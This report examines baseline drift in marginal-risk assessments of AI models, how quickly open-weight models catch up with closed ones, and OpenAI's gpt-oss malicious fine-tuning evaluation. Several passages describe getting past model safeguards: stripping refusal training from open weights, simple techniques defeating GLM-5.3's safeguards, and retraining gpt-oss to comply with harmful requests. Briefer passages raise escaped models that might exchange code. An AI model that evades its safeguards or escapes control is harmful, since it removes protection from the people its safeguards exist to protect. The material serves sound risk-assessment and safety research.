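# Baseline drift and one-way ratchets in judging AI risk

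## Marginal risk and how its baseline moves

The marginal risk of an AI model is the difference between the risk with that model and the risk in a stated situation without it, called the baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm from a model, or from all models together, with no baseline subtracted. Most of the harms at issue are very large, such as an epidemic that a terrorist group starts with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes human control.

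Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards those capabilities require. Many of these frameworks judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes every model already available, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can then add up to a large one. This loosening, called baseline drift, can be hard to reverse because some developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the copies.

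*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, describes four baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date (for instance, the models people had in 2023), the same developer's previous model, and a competitor's model. The UK's AI Security Institute used the third when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators must measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly before comparisons with it mean much. The first two baselines stay roughly fixed, while the other two move with each release.

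### Why assessors took up marginal risk

People assessed marginal risk in nuclear energy and transport before they did so in AI. The concept entered AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of that debate, an early policy brief had urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this suggestion into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) announced their paper when a US government agency was already collecting comments for a report on open models.

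Kapoor and colleagues objected that few studies had established whether language models made anyone more dangerous. Researchers had shown, for example, that a model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the risk. An assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions.

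They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Based on the evidence in early 2024, they rated the marginal risk from open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for that. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

On a strict reading, the original method was less prone to drift than its successors, because its second step describes the risk in a world without open models, which keeps earlier open releases out of the baseline. But Kapoor and colleagues also wrote of comparing a model with the status quo or with other reference points, including hypothetical ones, and left the choice to the assessor. Their method also assesses one release at a time, and none of its six steps adds up the risk across releases. They acknowledged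 that the method could not settle release decisions alone, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only risks that people already know about.

Marginal risk is also easier to estimate. Absolute risk is very hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and, as Williams and colleagues point out, there is little data. A comparison needs less data, since researchers can test whether people with a model get further on a task than people with only a search engine, without knowing how many of them would ever try to build a weapon.

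*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk mainly where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and not where AI creates the danger, as with a rogue AI system. A danger that AI creates has no earlier risk to subtract. The paper also identifies the gap that leads to the later problems. For many risks, nobody has settled whether the baseline includes current AI systems or, if it does, whether it includes a company's own models or only its competitors' models.

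### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) names the two main choices of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. (The label is loose, since people already had GPT-4 in 2023, but the important feature is that the date is fixed.) A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A pre-AI baseline is one kind of anchored baseline, which stays at one date or one set of tools. A post-AI baseline is a moving baseline, which takes in each new model as it appears.

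Alaga and Chen found that the developers' published policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They worried that a shift towards post-AI baselines would let each model look safe because it added little risk, even as the total risk became unacceptable. They asked developers, among other things, to state which baseline they use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, has since warned that small increases in risk over successive open-weight releases can compound into a large one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning. Its warning carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models.

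### The arithmetic of drift

The numbers in this example of the mechanism are invented, and nobody has measured the real quantities. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a rule lets a developer release a model if it adds no more than 0.5 in 10,000. Suppose also that anyone who wants to cause harm picks the most useful tool available, so the risk depends on the most dangerous model available.

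With an anchored baseline, the assessor compares every model with the original risk of 1 in 10,000, so the risk cannot pass 1.5 in 10,000 however many models are released. With a moving baseline, the assessor compares each model with the current level of risk. The first release can raise that level to 1.5 in 10,000, the second to 2 and the tenth to 6, and all ten will have passed the same test. In general, with a starting risk *B* and a permitted step *d*, *n* releases can raise the risk to *B* + *nd* under a moving baseline but only to *B* + *d* under an anchored one.

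A rule that permits a percentage increase is worse in the long run. If each release may raise the existing risk by 20 percent, the level after *n* releases is *B* × 1.2ⁿ. After ten releases, that is about 6.2 times the starting level. The table gives the highest level each rule permits, in chances per 10,000 a year.

| Releases | Up to 0.5 more each time, moving baseline | Up to 0.5 more, anchored baseline | Up to 20% more each time, moving baseline | Up to 20% more, anchored baseline |
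|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 1.2 |

The percentage rule is the stricter of the two until the tenth release, when it becomes the looser one. By then a single model may add slightly more than the whole of the original risk and still count as a 20 percent step. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. This general argument against percentages applies here because, under a moving baseline, the same percentage permits a larger absolute increase as the risk grows.

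Yearly levels of risk also add up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go given the danger of losing control of it, converts a cumulative hazard *H* to a probability with the standard formula 1 − e⁻ᴴ. If the ten releases in the first example come one a year and each uses its full allowance, the yearly levels rise from 1.5 to 6 in 10,000 in steps of 0.5. They sum to 37.5 in 10,000, or a probability of about 0.37 percent over the decade, compared with 0.15 percent if the level had stayed at 1.5. The level does not fall back if releases then stop. The paper separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world from the danger of training a stronger one, and a pause removes only the second.

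The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the online forum LessWrong, objects that a developer can exploit the rule by moving in smaller steps. The example supports this, since a single jump from 1 to 6 fails the test but ten steps of 0.5 pass. The post also points out that the rate of increase scales with the number of developers. Ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month add about 10 percent between them. In the first example, one developer with two releases a year would take five years to bring the level to 6, while five such developers would take one year.

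The table shows the most risk that each rule would allow. Real releases may add far less, and better defences could lower the risk between releases.

### Why the baseline does not come down

A post-AI baseline is the help a wrongdoer could get from the most helpful tool available. If *Aₜ* is the set of tools available at time *t*, and *r*(*x*) is the help that tool *x* gives, the baseline is the largest *r*(*x*) in *Aₜ*. A new model raises the baseline only if it gives more help than every tool already in the set, and the baseline can fall only if the most helpful tool is removed.

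A developer can remove a closed model from the baseline by withdrawing it, or tighten its safeguards, because users reach it only through the developer's service. Published weights never leave the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues listed the inability to rescind access among the distinctive properties of open models. Tse and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward.

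If assessors include closed models in the baseline, an open-weight model that only matches the best closed one seems to add no risk. Yet its release removes a safeguard, because a developer can withdraw access to a closed model but nobody can recall published weights. Kapoor and colleagues offer some protection against this mistake by requiring anyone who compares an open release with a restricted one to examine the defences around the restricted one as well.

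The capability available to wrongdoers ratchets upwards, but the associated risk can still fall. This could happen if, for example, DNA synthesis companies screen customers' sequences more carefully, or defenders use the same models to find and patch software flaws first.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with mature industries, which judge risk against a stable baseline. AI developers use baselines that differ and shift, so absolute risk can rise undetected. When a baseline in an older industry does move, it may well become stricter. Williams and colleagues cite a principle from European transport regulation known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. As trains become safer, the requirement on the next train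 becomes stricter, whereas a post-AI baseline allows a new AI system to be as dangerous as the worst existing one.

### Drift in the danger line and drift in the safeguards

A moving baseline can loosen either of two thresholds in safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes them as applied in sequence. The first, the capability threshold, is the level of ability at which a model could enable extreme harm if its developer released it without extra safeguards. The second, the deployment threshold, is the standard the safeguards must meet before release.

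If a developer's capability threshold covers only abilities that go beyond existing tools, an ability that would have crossed it last year may fall short this year just because another model now has it. A model with that ability then falls outside the category for which the framework requires safeguards, so the question of safeguards never comes up.

When the baseline for safeguards drifts, a developer still classifies its model as dangerous but protects it less, because a rival's equally capable model has weaker protection. A company can let this baseline move while keeping the one for classification fixed. Under Anthropic's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025, the company used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of how dangerous a model was. But it reserved the right to reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor crossed the same capability threshold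 without equivalent safeguards.

Outsiders are more likely to notice when a developer changes its safeguards than when it decides that a model doesn't qualify as dangerous. OpenAI, for example, commits to publicly acknowledging any such change in safeguards. When a model doesn't qualify as dangerous, the developer has no change to announce, and outsiders learn what happened only if it publishes its comparison with the baseline.

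### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

The drift in the table is slow. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". Each developer can defend each decision, no single release is to blame, and the rise in risk may go unnoticed unless someone tracks the total.

A baseline can also rise suddenly. Suppose that in the example one developer ignores the rule and publishes weights that take the level from 1 to 6 in a single release, a rise that took ten releases when developers complied. Every other developer may then go to 6.5 without breaking the rule, because the baseline is now 6. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

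The sudden case is also where an anchored baseline looks worst. A careful developer who holds to 1.5 when the public already has a model at 6 gives up a product and prevents very little harm. The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of this argument, warning that fixed historical standards could handicap developers whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide standards. It adds that fixed standards ignore how threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Any rule for fixing or resetting a baseline has to deal with these serious objections.

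The baseline can move even before anyone releases a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers what would happen if companies included in the baseline the models they expect from competitors. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### When the total stays flat and when it adds up

The case for letting the baseline move rests on substitution. If a terrorist can already use one model, and a second is no better for the purpose, releasing the second doesn't increase the total risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for open-weight models that only replicate abilities already cheap and easy to find elsewhere. The reasoning can fail in practice, depending on what wrongdoers know, how easily they can switch models, and whether two models together would help them more than one.

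Substitution does not stop drift, however. It applies to releases that equal the best tool available, while the arithmetic above concerns releases that go slightly beyond it. Even if every wrongdoer always switches to the best tool, that tool improves by the permitted step each time. Setting the permitted step at zero would end the drift on paper, but evaluators cannot enforce a limit on differences too small for them to detect, so some allowance would remain. Williams and colleagues expect faster erosion where companies assess marginal risk inaccurately.

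Each additional model adds to the risk of accidents, so the logic of substitution does not apply to them. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice or encourages suicide harms its own users, and a second unsafe chatbot exposes more people. Loss of control is similar. If one model carries a 1 percent chance of it, two independent models carry nearly double that, 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Williams and colleagues think the true figure could be higher, since models that escaped might exchange code or amplify one another's behaviour.

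Independence is a strong assumption, though. *marginal risk is bs* concedes in a footnote that developers all use similar technology, so if the danger lies in a common flaw, their models would tend to fail together and a second one would add little risk. It also concedes that very large risks overlap, since if either of two models would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. A reader's comment on the post gives an extreme case. Each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of having made it safe, and the outcome depends on whichever developer builds one first. The chance of catastrophe is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.28 percent with three. The third developer's marginal risk is under 3 percentage points because catastrophe is already very likely without it.

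When probabilities are as small as in the earlier example, independent risks roughly add, so anchoring the baseline gives less protection than the table suggests. If ten models with independent accidents each add 0.5 in 10,000 to an anchored baseline of 1 in 10,000, each passes when assessed alone, but the total risk rises to about 6 in 10,000. The ceiling of 1.5 holds only if the models substitute for one another or the assessor counts them all together.

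## How fast open-weight models catch up, and why release cannot be undone

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on which tests were used and when the gap was measured. Because published weights never leave the baseline, this lag is how long an advance by the leading companies takes to raise the baseline permanently.

### The lag in general ability

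Evaluators measure the lag by scoring an open-weight model on a set of tests and finding the date when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, Kimi matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

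The lag between open-weight and closed models grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a strong open-weight model, so figures taken on release days understate the usual lag. Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this by averaging over every day in a period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average lag was four months. This rule is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of random resamplings of the test scores. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag is six months.

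Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

The measured lag between open-weight and leading closed models depends heavily on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On a set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and three leading American models scored between 97 and 100, so that test shows no lag. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and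 the same three models scored between 61 and 80. Z.ai, the developer, had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months, while the task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could (2 to the power 4.4/5.5).

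### The lag in cyberattacks and biology

A general index can mislead about the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the lag for cyberattacks at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, on which GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

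CAISI also found a cyber lag of four months for GLM-5.2, shorter than the six months it found for general ability. Epoch AI, by contrast, found a longer lag for cyber than for general ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models on an index that Epoch built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The summary by Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counts the 6 to 7 months back from October, so the lag may have been shorter when the model came out in August. Still, the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch means that no standard correction can turn a general figure into a cyber one.

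Average scores can also hide the most dangerous ability. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In one of ten attempts, however, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated network with no active defenders. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, had averaged only 11 steps.

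The ability to build complete attacks soon reached open-weight models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks of this kind on its own. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks.

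Much less is known about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. This is indirect evidence, because a written exam is a poor test of whether a model can help someone in a laboratory.

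*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first International AI Safety Report, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. It also estimated that open-weight models generally lag the leading closed models by less than a year. If the same lag holds in biology, then during 2026 open-weight models would have reached the level that prompted those safeguards.

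The table lists the main estimates. One comes from Lyptus Research, which measured the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete, according to The Decoder.

| Measured by | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
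| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Evidence that the lag is shrinking is mixed. The best evidence comes from UK AISI, which had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Bengio and colleagues also wrote in November 2025 that the general gap had shortened over time. But Epoch AI's average general lag was slightly shorter for January 2023 to October 2025, at three months, than for 2026. Raschka's release-day figures show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in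 early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026.

Extrapolating from a single index can go badly wrong. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) drew a trend line through open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same firm. Mozilla found that the task length open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A similar extrapolation from those rates would put open-weight models level with closed ones in about eleven months.

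A steady lag does not slow the ratchet, since open-weight models then improve as fast as closed ones. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same. According to Lyptus Research's data, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. A model six months behind can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's at the slower rate, and about half as long at the faster rate.

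### Why other developers catch up

Training a model to a given level of capability becomes cheaper as developers find more efficient methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if one company spends $100 million on computing power to train a model, another could match it for about $41 million six months later, $17 million after a year and $3 million after two years.

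This explains only part of the catch-up. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or about one-eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released 173 days later. The models scored 150 and 148 on Epoch's general index, with overlapping margins of error. A sixfold yearly gain would account for a factor of only 2.3 over 173 days, which leaves a factor of about five. Some of that may be error, because Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Moonshot may also have trained its model more closely towards the tests, or learned from other companies' work.

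Some of that learning happens through ordinary research. Bengio and colleagues write that closed developers often adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that advances in closed systems inform open research. A more disputed route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that its developer doesn't have to repeat all the work behind them.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps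 US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The comparison between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 is consistent with either view. The Decoder raised the possibility that distillation also helps explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building complete attacks. If American companies block requests for such attacks, their models produce fewer examples for anyone to copy. The cause of the catch-up matters for policy, because American companies can make distillation harder but cannot stop training from becoming cheaper.

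### Why closed models come first, and what the interval is for

The leading companies have far more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. The leading companies also have a commercial reason to keep their weights private, since they sell access to their models. Distillation cannot easily put a follower ahead, because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

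Nothing guarantees the lag, however. If a leading company published the weights of its best model, the lag would fall to zero that day.

UK AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used that time with Mythos Preview, which scored about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index. Instead of releasing the model widely, Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to a similar open-weight model. An open-weight developer can also create a delay, though a much shorter one, by holding back its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August but withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

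Finding a flaw protects nobody until users have the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read users' files and stolen their passwords just by getting them to visit a malicious website. Finding flaws faster therefore creates more opportunities for attackers unless software companies also deliver the fixes faster.

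An assessor who includes closed models in the baseline would overlook the loss of this head start. Suppose one company gives a closed model to selected defenders, and another publishes weights with the same abilities a month later. The second release seems to add no risk, but it leaves the defenders one month to prepare instead of five.

### What publication makes permanent

People can run published weights without involving the developer. CAISI, for example, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 by downloading it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and running it on servers it rented. A developer therefore cannot watch for misuse of such copies, ban a user or repair a safeguard for everyone at once. If it publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

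Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo this training easily. CAISI therefore treats its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. People may not need to modify the model at all. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. UK AISI also met little resistance from recent open-weight models.

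When a website takes a model down, casual users have a harder time finding it, but the copies people have already downloaded remain. Anyone with a copy can upload the model elsewhere, perhaps under another name or with its refusals removed. Legal restrictions imposed after publication have the same problem.

### Evidence of real misuse

The clearest evidence comes from image models. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This misuse depends directly on people's freedom to modify the models.

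The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and harder to interpret. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. The timing fits the arrival of GLM-5.3 in August, but the centre did not separate attacks using open-weight models from those using resold access, so we cannot tell from its statement how much of the rise came from published weights.

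In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with the wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". But Lambert also thinks that the strain on security teams may be a sign of defenders doing their job. A rise in reported flaws is ambiguous because defenders also push the number up when they find and report more of them.

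Misuse of open-weight models is probably undercounted, because nobody can observe what people do with a copy on a private machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws its evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks from security analyses by AI companies, which can observe activity on their own services.

### What people can still change

A published model needs computers to run it, and providers can withdraw access to those. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on powerful data-centre chips, which most users would have to rent. A company that rents out chips or hosts open-weight models can check its customers, monitor their use and cut them off. But UK AISI points out that nobody can apply these measures to every copy, so a determined attacker can look for a careless host or buy hardware.

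Low running costs weaken this control further. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it tested. Restricting computing power could therefore hinder someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once, but it would do little against someone who needs only one attack to succeed.

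Defences can improve after a release, and open-weight models can help. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used such models to fend off an attack. Software companies can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would have closed the opening that Ament and colleagues used. These measures work against every copy of a model, including those that no host or developer can reach. They suit software better than biology, where a defence may mean developing a vaccine or improving ventilation in many buildings, and a few months is a short time for either.

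Governments can also restrict future releases. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have kept later American models out of the permanent baseline, but it would have left existing copies in circulation and would not have applied to the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

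## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the comparison with existing open models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after concluding that the models would add little to what people could already do with existing ones whose weights were open. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI had postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns.

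According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked two questions about the larger model because it could not recall the weights once they were released. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

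### How OpenAI played the attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated the danger by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI object that a determined attacker will modify the model before using it. Before gpt-oss-120b was released, they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

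OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on searching the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises, mostly from public competitions.

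They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary version. They also compared the biology results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

### The biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how scientists pick up in the laboratory. Another requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote from their own experience and that are not online.

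The table gives the models' percentage scores from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The last column gives the 80th-percentile expert score, except for the written answers, where OpenAI had only an approximate expert score.

| Test | gpt-oss before fine-tuning | gpt-oss after fine-tuning | Best other open-weight model | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 |
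| Long written answers | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The original model scored zero on the written answers because it refused to give them. After fine-tuning, it beat the experts on the written answers and on tacit knowledge, but scored well below them on both laboratory troubleshooting tests. It scored below o3 on all four tests, though the paper's text puts it one point ahead on tacit knowledge. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High.

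The fine-tuned gpt-oss model led other open-weight models on three tests and trailed on one. Wallace and colleagues describe most of these differences as small or within the noise, but its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant. They did not fine-tune the other models or give them a web browser, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

Even so, gpt-oss with no extra training also beat the other open-weight models significantly on TroubleshootingBench, by 4.6 points. If later open-weight models each added another 4.6 points, the third would pass the expert score of 36.4. A few steps of this size could therefore be enough to reach a level that matters, although a test score is not a level of risk.

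### The cyber results

The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking exercises. Neither model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon, so more training in hacking made little difference.

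They also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for the model's lack of skill, and found that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional-level exercises. That may be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but an intruder on a live system who needed hundreds of attempts would risk discovery.

For cyberattacks, o3 was the only model they used for comparison. OpenAI therefore applied the open-model test to biology alone.

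### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. According to OpenAI, they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, reports that an early version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models (METR, 2025).

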